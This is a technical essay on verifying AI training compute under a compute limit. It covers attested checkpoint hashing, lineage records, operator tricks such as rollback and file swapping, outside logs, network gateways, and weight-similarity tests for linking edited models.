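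There is also a trap in how developers store the weights. Training commonly uses a rounded copy of the weights at two bytes each, for speed, and a more precise copy at four bytes each. Wan and colleagues count the precise copy as part of the optimizer's information, along with Adam's two averages. The record should instead have three separate roots, for the rounded weights, the precise weights and the averages, so that a job starting from either set of weights has a match. (Deliberately converting the weights to another number format is a separate problem.)

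With eight GPUs per host, 8,192 chips need 1,024 confidential VMs, and one of them can sign for the rest. At the start of the job, this coordinator checks the others' attestations and sets up encrypted connections to them. At each save, the others send it their hashes. It checks that nothing is missing, calculates the roots and signs one record. If a host doesn't respond, the coordinator signs nothing and the job tries again.

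Collecting even short messages can be difficult at this scale. Wan and colleagues found that a single coordinator became overloaded with tens of thousands of GPUs, and communication failed. They switched to a tree, in which one process on each machine collects messages from the others and passes them to the leader of a group of machines. The hashes could travel the same way, as long as every machine along the route is attested. Planning what each of 8,960 GPUs should save took 62 seconds, but ByteCheckpoint reuses the plan until the arrangement changes. The map of blocks to chips could be reused in the same way.

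### What the hashing costs

A model with one trillion weights takes up 14 terabytes, at 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the rounded copy, 4 for the precise copy, and 8 for Adam's averages. Divided evenly among 8,192 chips, this is about 1.7 GB per chip. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives 840 GB for 70 billion weights, or 12 bytes each, because it leaves out the rounded copy.

If every chip also hashes its duplicate weights, the amount each chip hashes depends on how the model is spread across chips. Suppose one copy of the model occupies 128 chips, as in ByteDance's run, and there are 64 copies. Each chip then hashes about 17 GB, made up of 15.6 GB of rounded weights and 1.5 GB of everything else.

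Gan and Ghodsi provide the most useful measurements of speed. They used an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, to hash GPT2-XL, an old 8.6 GB language model. A CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. The GPU's largest speedup was 269 times, with SHA3, so it took no more than about 0.1 seconds with that function, or roughly 90 GB per second. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256, partly because modern CPUs have special instructions for it.

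| Who does the hashing | Data per device | Assumed speed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One VM, at the speed of PAL\*M's prototype | 14 TB | 0.5 GB/s | 7.8 hours |
| 1,024 VMs at the same speed | 13.7 GB | 0.5 GB/s | 27 seconds |
| 8,192 GPUs, each block once | 1.7 GB | 90 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |
| 8,192 GPUs, including duplicates | 17 GB | 90 GB/s | 0.19 seconds |

Splitting the work across hosts matters more than using GPUs, since even the slow prototype would finish in under half a minute on 1,024 hosts. With GPUs, an 87-day job that saved a checkpoint every hour and hashed every duplicate would spend a total of about seven minutes on hashing.

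These times are rough because they come from dividing one test result, on one model and one GPU. GPU memory is usually nearly full during training, so it helps that Sentry's fastest method hashes each tensor in place. It needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, while copying the tensors into one continuous area first would have needed another 8.6 GB. Gan and Ghodsi also got identical hashes on four different Nvidia GPUs, which matters if an operator moves a model to newer chips.

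Sentry would need changes before a verifier could rely on it. It starts its blocks at the beginning of each tensor in the GPU's memory, so a sharded model's blocks would depend on how it was split. Sentry also trusts the model's signer to be honest and copies their private key into the GPU's memory. That makes sense for protecting users from tampered downloads, but here the signer is the party under inspection. The approved software in a confidential VM could run the same hashing code on an attested GPU and keep the key outside the GPU's memory.

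Spoczynski and Melara, who also worked on Atlas, propose a similar system for Intel GPUs in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025). Their figures are harder to use because they claim a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or under 0.1 seconds for a 100 GB model, but also say the time for such a model falls from minutes to "seconds". Even if hashing 100 GB took 10 seconds, a chip would hash its 1.7 GB in 0.17 seconds, which is still a short pause.

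Spoczynski and Melara's method for several GPUs splits the model into one shard per GPU, hashes each shard, and builds a Merkle tree from the hashes. In their sample code, the same model would therefore have a different root on four GPUs than on eight. Their method for models that don't fit in a GPU's memory is more useful. It loads and hashes one fixed-size chunk at a time, so if the chunks followed the standard grid, an auditor with a single GPU could recalculate the root of a model trained on thousands. Spoczynski and Melara can't yet attest to the GPU's work, but they expect to do so with a future extension of Intel TDX.

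Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measured how much training slows when it has to stop until hashing finishes. Their system splits each tensor into chunks, hashes the chunks in parallel on the GPU, and combines the results on the CPU. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, using an optimizer that stores less than Adam. Training on 2,048 examples took 62.8 seconds without their system and 76.1 seconds with it, an increase of 21%, most of it caused by hashing.

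Jin and colleagues record the state of the model every eight training steps, or about every five seconds, so that they can re-run any short stretch of training. They also hash many of the intermediate results at every step. The whole system added about 0.8 seconds per eight steps. A 0.8-second pause once an hour would slow training by only about 0.02%.

### Saving while training continues

Developers don't want thousands of chips to wait while files are written to storage. An asynchronous save avoids most of this wait. The GPUs quickly copy their data to the host's memory and go back to training, and the host writes the files in the background. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that an ordinary save of a model with 70 billion weights stops training for 30 to 60 seconds, and that an asynchronous save stops it for less than one second. In ByteDance's run on 8,960 GPUs, the pause averaged 0.59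 seconds, while the complete save took 51 seconds.

The hash has to match the copy, because the GPUs keep changing the live weights and hashing those in the background would mix numbers from different steps. The GPUs could hash their data during the pause, lengthening it by 0.02 to 0.19 seconds on the estimates above. Or the VMs could hash the copies in their protected memory afterwards, which would take about 27 seconds even at the speed of PAL\*M's prototype and wouldn't interrupt training.

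Hashing during the pause also prevents part of the checkpoint from reaching the operator's disks before the record exists. This could happen with background hashing because ByteCheckpoint starts uploading some pieces while it is still processing others. The coordinator should sign the record before any data leaves protected memory. If it waited for the storage system to confirm the upload, an operator could withhold the confirmation and keep a checkpoint with no record. If an upload fails after signing, there will be a record of a checkpoint that nobody can load, but this does no harm.

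### How this differs from OpenSSF Model Signing

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has a standard for signing models. The signature covers a manifest, which lists the model's files with a hash for each. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. Google, which worked on the signing software with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, says it lets users verify that they have exactly the model its developers created.

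File hashes work well for verifying a published model because its files aren't supposed to change, and anyone can check them with ordinary tools without knowing about tensors. But a manifest of file hashes for a checkpoint saved from 4,096 chips won't match one for the same checkpoint saved from 8,192, so it can't reliably link training jobs. Google also notes that the guarantee assumes the training infrastructure is trustworthy. The publisher signs with its own key, so an operator could sign a valid manifest for a model it trained in violation of a limit.

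The two methods could still work together. The OpenSSF format allows optional metadata, so a developer could include the layout-independent root of the published weights. If another company later fine-tuned the model, its hardware would calculate the same root when loading the weights, however many chips it used, and the verifier could use that root to find the original developer's lineage record.

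## What can go wrong while a checkpoint sits in ordinary storage?

A checkpoint may spend minutes or months on the operator's disks before another job loads it. The operator can swap, delay or delete any file there, including the lineage records. So even if nobody edits the weights, a job may load a different checkpoint from the one its software checked, and the verifier may never see some of the records.

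### The gap between checking and use

Suppose the operator has two checkpoints, one that took 1×10^25 FLOP to train and one that took 9×10^25. The approved software opens the first, hashes it and closes the file. The operator then swaps the two files, so the training program opens the second one. The record lists the first checkpoint as the parent, so the recorded total is 8×10^25 FLOP too low, although every hash and signature is valid. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw.

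When memory runs short, Linux may discard part of a file it has already read and fetch it from the disk again later, by which time the operator may have changed it. In a run with many copies of the model, the operator could also give one checkpoint to the copy that the software hashes and a different one to the others. Signing the file doesn't solve the problem. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in confidential VMs, points out that a malicious host can change the disk after the VM has verified the signature.

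The remedy is to hash the bytes as they arrive in protected memory and train from that same copy. Memory shouldn't be a problem, because a 14-terabyte checkpoint comes to about 14 GB per host when 1,024 hosts share it. The software should also hash every copy of the model, or hash one copy and send its weights to the others. Swapping the checkpoint before it is read then does no harm, because the record contains the hash of the checkpoint the job used.

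### Checking every block with dm-verity

Some jobs must load one particular checkpoint, such as an approved base model, or read parts of it several times. Linux has a feature for this called dm-verity, which checks a read-only disk block by block. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page explains how it works:

1. A tool divides the disk into blocks, typically of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one.
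2. It packs the 32-byte hashes into blocks of their own, 128 to a block, and hashes those. It repeats this until a single root hash remains.
3. The system starts with the root hash from a trusted source.
4. Whenever a program reads from the disk, the kernel hashes the block and checks it against the tree, up to the root. If anything doesn't match, the read fails.

In the documentation's example, a disk has 32,768 blocks, or about 134 MB. The hashes of those blocks fill 256 blocks, the hashes of those 256 fill two more, and the hashes of those two go into one block at the top. The hash tree adds only about 0.8% to the disk's size.

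By default, dm-verity accepts any root it receives, but it can be set to check a signature on the root first. Tinfoil puts the root in the kernel's startup command, which is part of the VM's launch hash, so the attestation also determines which weights the VM can load. This would be inconvenient for lineage records because every new parent would change the launch hash, and the verifier could no longer compare it with the hash of one approved image. It would be simpler to give the root to the approved software as an input and include it in the signed record.

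The verifier also has to check dm-verity's settings. With the option "check_at_most_once", the kernel saves processing time by checking each block only on the first read. According to the documentation, this detects tampering done before the system starts but not while it is running, so a block can again be changed between being checked and being used. Another option, "ignore_corruption", logs bad blocks but still lets the program read them.

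Tinfoil measured the overhead on models of up to 554 GB. Loading from a fast disk took about 80% longer, and building the disk image for the largest model took over 13 minutes. These are the company's own figures, for models that only answer prompts. An 80% longer load hardly matters to a training job that loads a checkpoint once and then runs for weeks.

But dm-verity can protect only the checkpoint that a job loads, because the job has to write its output to another disk. The dm-verity root also depends on how the files are arranged on the disk, so the lineage record still needs the layout-independent root to link the jobs.

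### An old checkpoint creates a branch

The operator might also return an old checkpoint in place of the newest one. The old checkpoint is genuine, so it still passes the hash and signature checks. *Memoir* (Parno, Lorch and colleagues, 2011) calls this a rollback attack and describes an early system for preventing it. In its example, an attacker undoes a user's password change by returning the password program's old data.

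*The Forking Way* (2024) describes the attack with a simple formula. A protected program moves from one state to the next by

s_j = f(s_(j−1), i_j)

where s is the program's state and i is an input. Normally the program goes from s_0 to s_1 and then to s_2 = f(s_1, i_2). If the host restarts it after s_1 and returns s_0, the next state is f(s_0, i_2), as if the first input had never arrived. The host can get a similar result by cloning, which means starting a second copy of the program and giving each copy a different input.

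This is serious for a password program, but for a checkpoint it only creates another branch, like jobs B and C in the earlier example (4×10^25 FLOP for A, 3×10^25 for B and 2×10^25 for C). If the operator gives C the checkpoint from A instead of B's, C's record contains A's hash. C's total is then A plus C, or 6×10^25 FLOP, which is correct because C's weights include none of B's training.

This works only if the compute total and the checkpoint's hash are in the same signed record. If the software kept the running total in a separate file, the operator could return the newest weights with an older, lower total.

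### An old copy of the log can hide jobs

A rollback does more damage to the list of records. Suppose the VM that signs the records keeps its log and its next sequence number on the operator's disk. A's record is number 1 and B's is number 2. The operator shuts down the VM, restores a copy of the log from before B, and runs C, which also gets number 2. The verifier receives A's record as number 1 and C's as number 2, with valid signatures, no gap, and no record of B. The operator could also fork the log by running B and C at the same time on two VMs with the same log and showing the verifier only one of the two records.

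Both tricks fail if the verifier already has B's record, so the operator has to withhold it. The operator might also withhold the record without altering the log, which leaves a gap in the sequence numbers as soon as the next record arrives.

What the verifier can find out then depends on where B's checkpoint goes:

- If job D loads it on attested chips, D's record contains a parent hash that matches nothing. The verifier can see that D's total is incomplete, though not that 7×10^25 FLOP is missing.
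- If the checkpoint goes only to servers that answer prompts, or to chips outside the agreement, no later record contains its hash. The chain looks complete.

In the second case, the remaining evidence is the chip time that B used and any data that left the cluster.

### Counters that can't go backwards

A VM loses its memory when it restarts, so it depends on the host to return its saved data. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues, 2017) concludes that, without extra hardware, a protected program can't both recover smoothly from crashes and prevent rollback, because the host it relies on is also the attacker.

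The usual extra hardware is a counter that can only go up. The program raises the counter whenever its state changes and saves the new value with its data. After a restart, it rejects any data with a lower value. But Parno and colleagues point out that if the machine crashes after raising the counter and before saving the data, the counter will be one higher than the value in any saved copy. The program will then reject every copy and never run again.

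Their solution is to keep a short summary of the program's history in protected memory, and to let the program repeat only its last step after a crash. A program that signs lineage records could use the same idea:

1. It writes the new record R_n to the operator's disk, without a signature.
2. It calculates h_n = H(h_(n−1), R_n), where H is the hash function, and stores h_n in protected memory that survives a restart.
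3. It signs R_n.

If the machine crashes between steps 2 and 3, the program requests R_n again and signs it only if its hash still produces h_n, so the operator can't substitute a different record. If the machine crashes before step 2, the protected memory still holds h_(n−1), and the unsigned record has no effect. Parno and colleagues' method requires a program that gives the same result whenever it repeats a step, which a small signing program can do even though GPU training often doesn't.

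*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) similarly requires that, after a crash, the program either recover its latest state or stop if it detects tampering.

The slowness and wear of counters matter much less for lineage records than for data written every second. *Speicher* (2019), a design for protected storage, describes the counters in Intel's SGX as extremely slow and wearing out within a couple of days. The TPM standard that Parno and colleagues used required a counter to support only one increase every five seconds, and they expected a TPM's protected memory to last for about 100,000 writes. One write per second would reach that number in less than 28 hours, but a job that saves a checkpoint every hour would take over 11 years.

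Who controls the counter matters more. An operator that can attach the VM to a new TPM can restart the count from zero. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) avoids relying on one machine by having several processors keep each other's counters, so an attacker has to reset all of them at once to hide a rollback. This works well when the machines have different owners, but an operator that owns them all can reset them together by switching off its data centre. At least one machine would have to belong to the verifier or someone else the operator can't command.

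### Logs outside the operator's control

A simpler option is to send every record to an outside append-only log. The records are the leaves of a Merkle tree, and the log's owner signs a new root after each addition. Anyone who kept an earlier root can ask for a short proof that the new tree still contains everything in the old one. Restoring an old disk in the data centre doesn't change this log, so C's attempt to reuse number 2 would be obvious.

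The log can be public without revealing much if the operator publishes only a hash of each record and shows the record itself to the verifier. Atlas, the Intel system that links each record to earlier ones, uses Rekor, an existing public-log program for software signatures. Spoczynski and colleagues say that their log makes deliberate omissions detectable. That is true if a later record refers to the missing one, but no log can reveal a job that nobody submitted and no later job depends on.

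They also assume that the log's owner is honest. A dishonest owner could show one version of the log to the data centre and another to the verifier. Brandenburger and colleagues describe fork-linearizability, the best protection available to users who never contact each other and have no protected memory. With this protection, once two users have seen different versions, the owner must keep those versions separate forever or be caught. Under a treaty, the parties could expose the deception by comparing their latest roots.

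To stop the operator from withholding records, the approved software can hold back a checkpoint until it receives a signed receipt from the log. The operator can still block the message, but then it doesn't get the checkpoint. *CRISP* (2024), a system for protecting files in the cloud, warns that asking a remote party for help slows programs down considerably. That delay is a problem for a database that writes constantly, but not for a job that needs one receipt an hour. An honest operator could still lose its latest checkpoint if the network fails before the receipt arrives, unless the software can save an encrypted copy while it waits.

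### Accounting for every device's time

Sequence numbers work best if each device keeps its own count. Even then, an operator who withholds only the newest records leaves no gap in the sequence yet. The verifier can check for this by sending the device a random number to sign together with its latest sequence number.

The records should also cover all of the device's time, including when it is idle. Suppose 10,000 chips have each been in service for 720 hours (30 days), but their records cover only 700. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the chips could perform about 2.9×10^23 FLOP in the missing 20 hours, slightly less than it took to train GPT-3.

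However, a chip can't sign anything while it is switched off, and a GPU outside confidential mode produces no records, so an operator could blame the missing 20 hours on a power cut. To tell a power cut from a hidden job, the verifier would need other evidence, such as electricity readings or the inspections that Shavit proposed.

### Checkpoints that only approved software can open

Software in the VM could encrypt each checkpoint before saving it, with the key available only to approved software. The operator then couldn't use a withheld checkpoint outside the attested chips, and any job that loaded it would produce a record.

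Intel's SGX has a built-in feature called sealing, in which a protected program encrypts data with a key that the processor derives for it. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (2026) explains that if a program seals data to its developer's identity, any program from the same developer can open it on the same machine. The paper is about ordinary SGX software, but in a data centre the operator may be the developer. The operator could then write a second program that opens the checkpoint and copies out the weights.

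The key should therefore depend on the exact code. This is stricter but less convenient, because even a small bug fix changes the code's hash and prevents the new version from opening old checkpoints. A training cluster also has to open checkpoints on machines other than the one that saved them. A better arrangement is a key server that gives the key to any VM with a valid attestation and an approved launch hash. Tinfoil describes a similar arrangement for customers who want to keep their weights private from Tinfoil.

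If the operator controls the key server, it can take the keys, but if the verifier does, it could read the weights or lock the company out of a model that cost billions to train. The two could each hold half of every key, with attested software combining the halves, but a fault in that software would expose every key.

Developers also need unencrypted weights for legitimate reasons, such as publishing a model or running it on another company's servers. The approved software could allow this through an export function that signs a record before decrypting the weights. After the export, the verifier has a record of the model but no control over what happens to it. Encryption also doesn't prevent rollback, because the software can decrypt an old checkpoint as easily as a new one.

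### Recording everything that crosses the cluster's edge

All of these defences rely on software or hardware inside the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published in April 2026, proposes an outside check. A gateway device on every network link between the cluster and the rest of the world would hash all data passing in either direction.

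1. The gateway rewrites the packets' headers and evens out their timing, so that the operator can't easily hide messages in them.
2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups of an agreed size.
3. It sends the hashes, and nothing else, to the verifier over an optical fibre. A passive splitter in the fibre gives the operator an identical copy.
4. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The operator also recalculates the hashes, to make sure the gateway isn't leaking secrets.
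5. The operator keeps the original data. The verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the verifier.

Neither side has to trust the other's processors, but both have to trust the splitter. The splitter can be as simple as two strands of glass fused together, which both sides can inspect.

The proposal estimates the storage needed for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering prompts at full capacity and producing 200 million tokens (short pieces of text) per second. If the gateway hashed every token's packet separately, the verifier would collect about 200 petabytes of hashes a year, and the operator would have to keep about 1,260 petabytes of data. At €500 for a 28-terabyte disk, the operator's storage would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. The estimate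 is deliberately pessimistic, and hashing packets in groups of 100 would reduce the verifier's hashes to 2 petabytes a year.

Checkpoint traffic comes in bursts. Saving 14 terabytes every hour averages about 4 GB per second, a tenth of the traffic in that estimate, but if each save has to finish within a minute, the links must carry over 230 GB per second. Cankaya, the proposal's lead author, accepts in the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that training is harder to monitor than answering prompts. The verifier would need either a boundary around the whole training cluster or taps on the storage network, and the taps would probably have to sample the traffic at random because there is so much of it.

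If the disks are inside the boundary, the gateway doesn't see ordinary loads and saves. It is most useful when weights leave the cluster, since that is when a withheld record would otherwise leave no trace in the chain. Suppose the operator hides job B's record and sends the checkpoint to another site. The verifier has hashes for the 14-terabyte transfer and arrival times from its own clock, so the operator can't backdate the transfer, and the verifier can ask for the data. The secure facility would recalculate the gateway's hashes to confirm that the data is genuine, then calculate the layout-independent root and look for it in the log. If the operator had encrypted the transfer, it would also have to supply the key.

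The gateway's hashes can't replace the ones taken inside the VM, because a gateway hash covers an arbitrary slice of traffic and doesn't show which job produced the data or how much compute the job used. Somebody also has to make sure the hashes reach the verifier. Cankaya suggests that the gateway could sign a running Merkle root of everything it has sent, which would reveal any hashes the operator had removed.

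The design works only if all data leaving the building passes through the gateway. Someone could bypass it by carrying out a checkpoint on a few disks, so guards or cameras would have to watch the site. The operator might also hide data in the model's ordinary answers, which is the largest remaining leak according to the proposal. In the worst case, a large cluster could send out a whole model this way. Nobody has built the gateway yet. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. According to the proposal, a small team of engineers should be able to build a demonstration device in a few months, since similar equipment already monitors stock exchanges and military networks.

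## What if the weights are edited between jobs?

Suppose job A saves a checkpoint, and the operator opens the file on an ordinary computer and flips the last bit of one weight. In a four-byte number, this changes the weight by about one part in ten million, and the model behaves as before. But the file's hash is now unrelated to the one in A's record. When job B loads the file, the verifier can't link it to A, so it can't tell that A's 4×10^25 FLOP belong in B's total.

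If job B loads a checkpoint whose hash exactly matches one that job A saved, that proves B's model comes from A's. Honest developers often edit checkpoints between jobs, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the models are unrelated or that anyone cheated.

### Ordinary edits that break the link

Averaging is common at the end of pre-training, because the average of several recent checkpoints is often better than any one of them. The base model released with the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is the average of the last six checkpoints, saved 25 training steps apart, so its weights match none of the checkpoints that the training job saved. *WSM* (2025), a paper on averaging checkpoints instead of lowering the learning rate, cites the Llama 3 and DeepSeek reports as evidence that the technique is useful at industrial scale. But *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*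 (2026) reports trying several averages and doesn't consider them a decisive source of extra capability.

Further training can also start from averaged weights. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes this as a way to make training more stable, and calls the method PMA-init. Such a job's parent is a checkpoint that no training job saved.

Other edits happen after release. Developers round weights to fewer bits, merge several fine-tuned models into one, or add a LoRA adapter's weights to the base model's. Even changing the file format can reorder the weights. In their work on *modelDNA*, a tool for tracing models to their parent models, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) found that the usual converter to GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, reorders rows in the attention matrices of Llama-type models.

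Some edits change the model's shape. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B and training the result further. *FNF* (2026), a paper on identifying copied models, cites SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers expanded Mistral-7B from 32 layers to 48. Changing the vocabulary adds or removes rows in the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back.

Records of these edits are often missing. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, had about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir cite earlier research in which more than 60% of its models had no parent model listed.

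Listing a separate hash for each tensor would preserve some links. If a developer adds 1,000 tokens to the vocabulary, only the two token tables change, and the other tensors still match. This would help honest developers, but an operator could defeat it by changing one weight in every tensor.

### Running the edit inside the trusted boundary

The main remedy is to run the edit in attested software that records the hashes of the parent checkpoints, the program used, and the hash of the output. Atlas, Intel's system for chaining signed records, already requires this for every change to a model.

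Suppose job A used 4×10^25 FLOP, and its last three saves came after 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0×10^25. The operator wants to average them. *Extra-Merge* (2026) gives the formula for a plain average of n checkpoints saved τ steps apart:

θ_avg = (1/n) × (θ_t + θ_(t−τ) + … + θ_(t−(n−1)τ))

Here θ_t is the set of weights after step t, and n is 3. The record for this edit has the same fields as the record for a training job, with one addition for the settings:

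| Field | Contents for the average |
|---|---|
| p, parents | The weights hashes of all three checkpoints, with the optimizer entries empty |
| Settings | The coefficients 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 |
| w, output weights | The hash of the average |
| o, output optimizer state | Empty |
| m, code measurement | The hash of the approved averaging program |
| f, compute | 3×10^12 FLOP for a trillion weights: two additions and a division for each |
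| t and d | The processor time and the identities of the processors |
| s | The next sequence number |

The three parents lie on one chain, so the verifier counts A's work once and gets a total of 4.0×10^25.

Computing the average doesn't require a GPU, and each machine can work on its own part of the model. A.X K2's developers computed their average shard by shard. For a trillion weights, the three inputs and the output total 16 terabytes, so hashing them would take slightly longer than hashing a 14-terabyte checkpoint.

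The quantization proof in PAL\*M (Chantasantitam and colleagues) is a working example of such a record. It contains the model's hashes from before and after the edit. The approved software chooses the edit from a fixed set of functions, so the operator can't substitute its own. PAL\*M's format has room for one model and an optional adapter, so it would need a list of parents to cover a model made by averaging several others. Records in Atlas (Spoczynski and colleagues) already allow several parents.

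The editing program has to reject weights from unknown sources. Otherwise, the operator could subtract the weights of a model trained with little compute from those of a model trained with much more, and present the difference as an "adapter". Merging this adapter into the first model would recreate the second, but the record would list only the first. Spoczynski and Melara argue that adapters need measurements that cover both the base model and the adapter and bind them together. Enforcing a compute limit also requires the adapter to have its own lineage record. The program's settings should contain only a few numbers, so that nobody can hide weights there.

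If an engineer has already averaged the three checkpoints on an ordinary computer, the operator can run the approved program on the same checkpoints. The result may differ slightly because of rounding, but the next job can load the new, recorded average.

### Three rules for an unlinked checkpoint

Some checkpoints will still arrive without a record. The approved software could refuse to load them. The verifier could instead add an assumed amount of earlier compute to the job's total, or accept the checkpoints once the operator explains where they came from and someone checks the explanation.

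Consider a limit of 10^26 FLOP and three operators:

- A small company fine-tunes an openly published model with 7 billion weights, using 10^21 FLOP. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so if the original developer used 2 trillion tokens, as for Llama 2, the earlier compute was 6 × 7×10^9 × 2×10^12 = 8.4×10^22 FLOP.
- An honest laboratory has a model with a trillion weights that took 4×10^25 FLOP. An engineer averaged its checkpoints on an ordinary computer, and the next job will use 3×10^25.
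- A cheating operator has a model of the same size that took 9×10^25 FLOP. It changes one bit and plans to use another 3×10^25.

An assumed charge could be the same for every model, such as 5×10^25 FLOP, or depend on the model's size. For the size-based charge in the table below, the verifier assumes that every unlinked model was trained on 40 trillion tokens.

| | Small company | Honest laboratory | Cheating operator |
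|---|---|---|---|
| True total | 8.5×10^22 | 7×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Refuse to load | Blocked | Must repeat the average | Blocked |
| Charge 5×10^25 | 5×10^25, allowed | 8×10^25, allowed | 8×10^25, wrongly allowed |
| Charge by size | 1.7×10^24, allowed | 2.7×10^26, blocked | 2.7×10^26, blocked |
| Check an explanation | 8.5×10^22, allowed | 7×10^25, allowed | Blocked unless a false explanation succeeds |

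Refusal is the simplest rule, but it hurts users of openly published weights most, because they usually can't produce a record of somebody else's training. The laboratory loses only the time needed to redo the averaging.

The fixed charge instead makes the small company's total about 600 times too high and the cheating operator's total 4×10^25 FLOP too low. Any operator whose hidden compute exceeds the charge gains by breaking the link. Raising the charge to 10^26 FLOP would prevent this, but then nobody could train from an unlinked checkpoint, which amounts to refusal.

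Charging by size burdens users of small models much less. The company's total is still about 20 times too high but well below the limit. The charge becomes a serious burden for larger open models. For one with 400 billion weights, it would be 9.6×10^25 FLOP, leaving only 4×10^24 for the user's own work. Training a small model can also take more compute than the charge assumes, for example if its developer used a lot of reinforcement learning.

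Checking explanations gives the most accurate totals but takes the most work. For well-known open models, the verifier could do most of this work in advance by registering the hashes of the published weights and of common conversions, with an estimate of the training compute. A user who downloaded the original file would then not need to explain it, but someone using an undocumented merge from Hugging Face might not know how its weights were produced.

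It therefore seems sensible to estimate a model's prior training compute from its size unless the operator can prove a lower figure. Most users of small open models could accept the estimate, while operators near the limit would have a strong reason to keep records. If an operator says a particular edit changed the weights, attested software can repeat the edit and check whether the hashes match.

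### Comparing the weights numerically

If nobody can repeat the edit, software in a confidential VM could compare the weights and sign only the result, so the verifier wouldn't see either model. A simple measure is relative distance:

d(A, B) = ‖A − B‖ / ‖A‖

‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in A. If A has the weights (3, 4) and B has (3, 4.1), the distance is 0.1/5, or 2%.

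Bin Adil and Aamir use a related measure, cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. If the two sets have the same overall size, a cosine of c corresponds to a relative distance of √(2 − 2c). Their results convert as follows:

| Comparison | Cosine | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and a lightly fine-tuned version | 0.9998 | 0.02 |
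| Mistral-7B and a 4-bit copy | 0.998 | 0.06 |
| The same 4-bit copy and an unrelated model of the same shape | 0.003 | 1.41 |

Relative distance still links a model to its parent after rounding or light fine-tuning, and unrelated models are much further apart. But the 4-bit copy is further from its parent than the fine-tuned model is, so a small distance doesn't show that an edit involved no training. If an operator claims that it only converted a file, the software should check this by repeating the conversion.

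The operator would have to keep every earlier checkpoint for these comparisons, unless the approved software saved a small sample of each. Bin Adil and Aamir's fingerprints take up about 1.5 MB per model and include weights from fixed positions, which are chosen using a published seed. That suits a public tool, but the positions should be secret for lineage records. Otherwise, an operator could change only the sampled weights.

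### Why reordering defeats a simple comparison

A layer's hidden units are the intermediate values it calculates, and their order doesn't matter. Take a layer with one input x and two hidden units:

output = 2 × r(3x) + 5 × r(1x)

Here r replaces negative numbers with zero. Swapping the units gives 5 × r(1x) + 2 × r(3x), which is the same function. But if a program lists the incoming weights and then the outgoing ones, the swap changes the list from (3, 1, 2, 5) to (1, 3, 5, 2), a relative distance of 0.82.

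Llama-2-7B has 11,008 such units in each of its 32 layers, and an operator could shuffle them all in moments. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Cosine similarity with the base model fell by 0.93 to 0.99, enough to make a fine-tuned version look unrelated to its base.

Their own method multiplies each unit's incoming and outgoing weights and adds the products. In the small example, this gives 3×2 + 1×5 = 11 before the swap and 1×5 + 3×2 = 11 after it. With full matrices, the product is

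M = W_out × W_in

and it stays the same however the operator orders the units. It also stays the same if the operator multiplies a unit's incoming weights by ten and divides its outgoing weights by ten. Thakur and Khoury remove a part of M that independently trained models have in common, then compare the rest.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that matches up the units of two models before comparing them. In many language models, each hidden unit has two sets of incoming weights, the gate and up projections. The test pairs the two models' units by their gate values, pairs them again by their up values, and checks whether the pairings agree. In unrelated models the pairings agree only by chance, but in a shuffled copy they still agree, because the operator has to move both sets of weights together to preserve the output.

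The spectral features of a matrix, such as its singular values, don't depend on the order of its rows either. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that fingerprints based on these features stay similar after instruction tuning, quantization and pruning.

### How often these methods are wrong

The published tests contain very few errors, but most of them are small.

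| Test | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, models like Llama-7B | 69 | 141 | No related pair missed |
| Bin Adil and Aamir, public models | 13 | 107 | None |
| Thakur and Khoury, small GPT-2 models | 21 | 24 | None |
| Thakur and Khoury, public models like Llama-2-7B | 3 | 7 | None |

Zhu and colleagues have the strongest evidence. A p-value is the chance that two independent models would give a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For all 69 related pairs, it was too small for a 64-bit number to represent, so a verifier could set a very strict threshold and still detect every pair. The version of their test that withstands shuffling doesn't give exact p-values, though its results on the unrelated pairs looked much like true p-values.

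Even with no false matches in 107 pairs, the true false-match rate could be almost 3%. At that rate, a verifier comparing an unlinked checkpoint with 1,000 earlier ones would get about 28 false matches. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake their tool could make, so it gives no verdict when the evidence is weak. A verifier could similarly treat a match as a reason to question the operator, and add the parent's compute only after hearing the answer.

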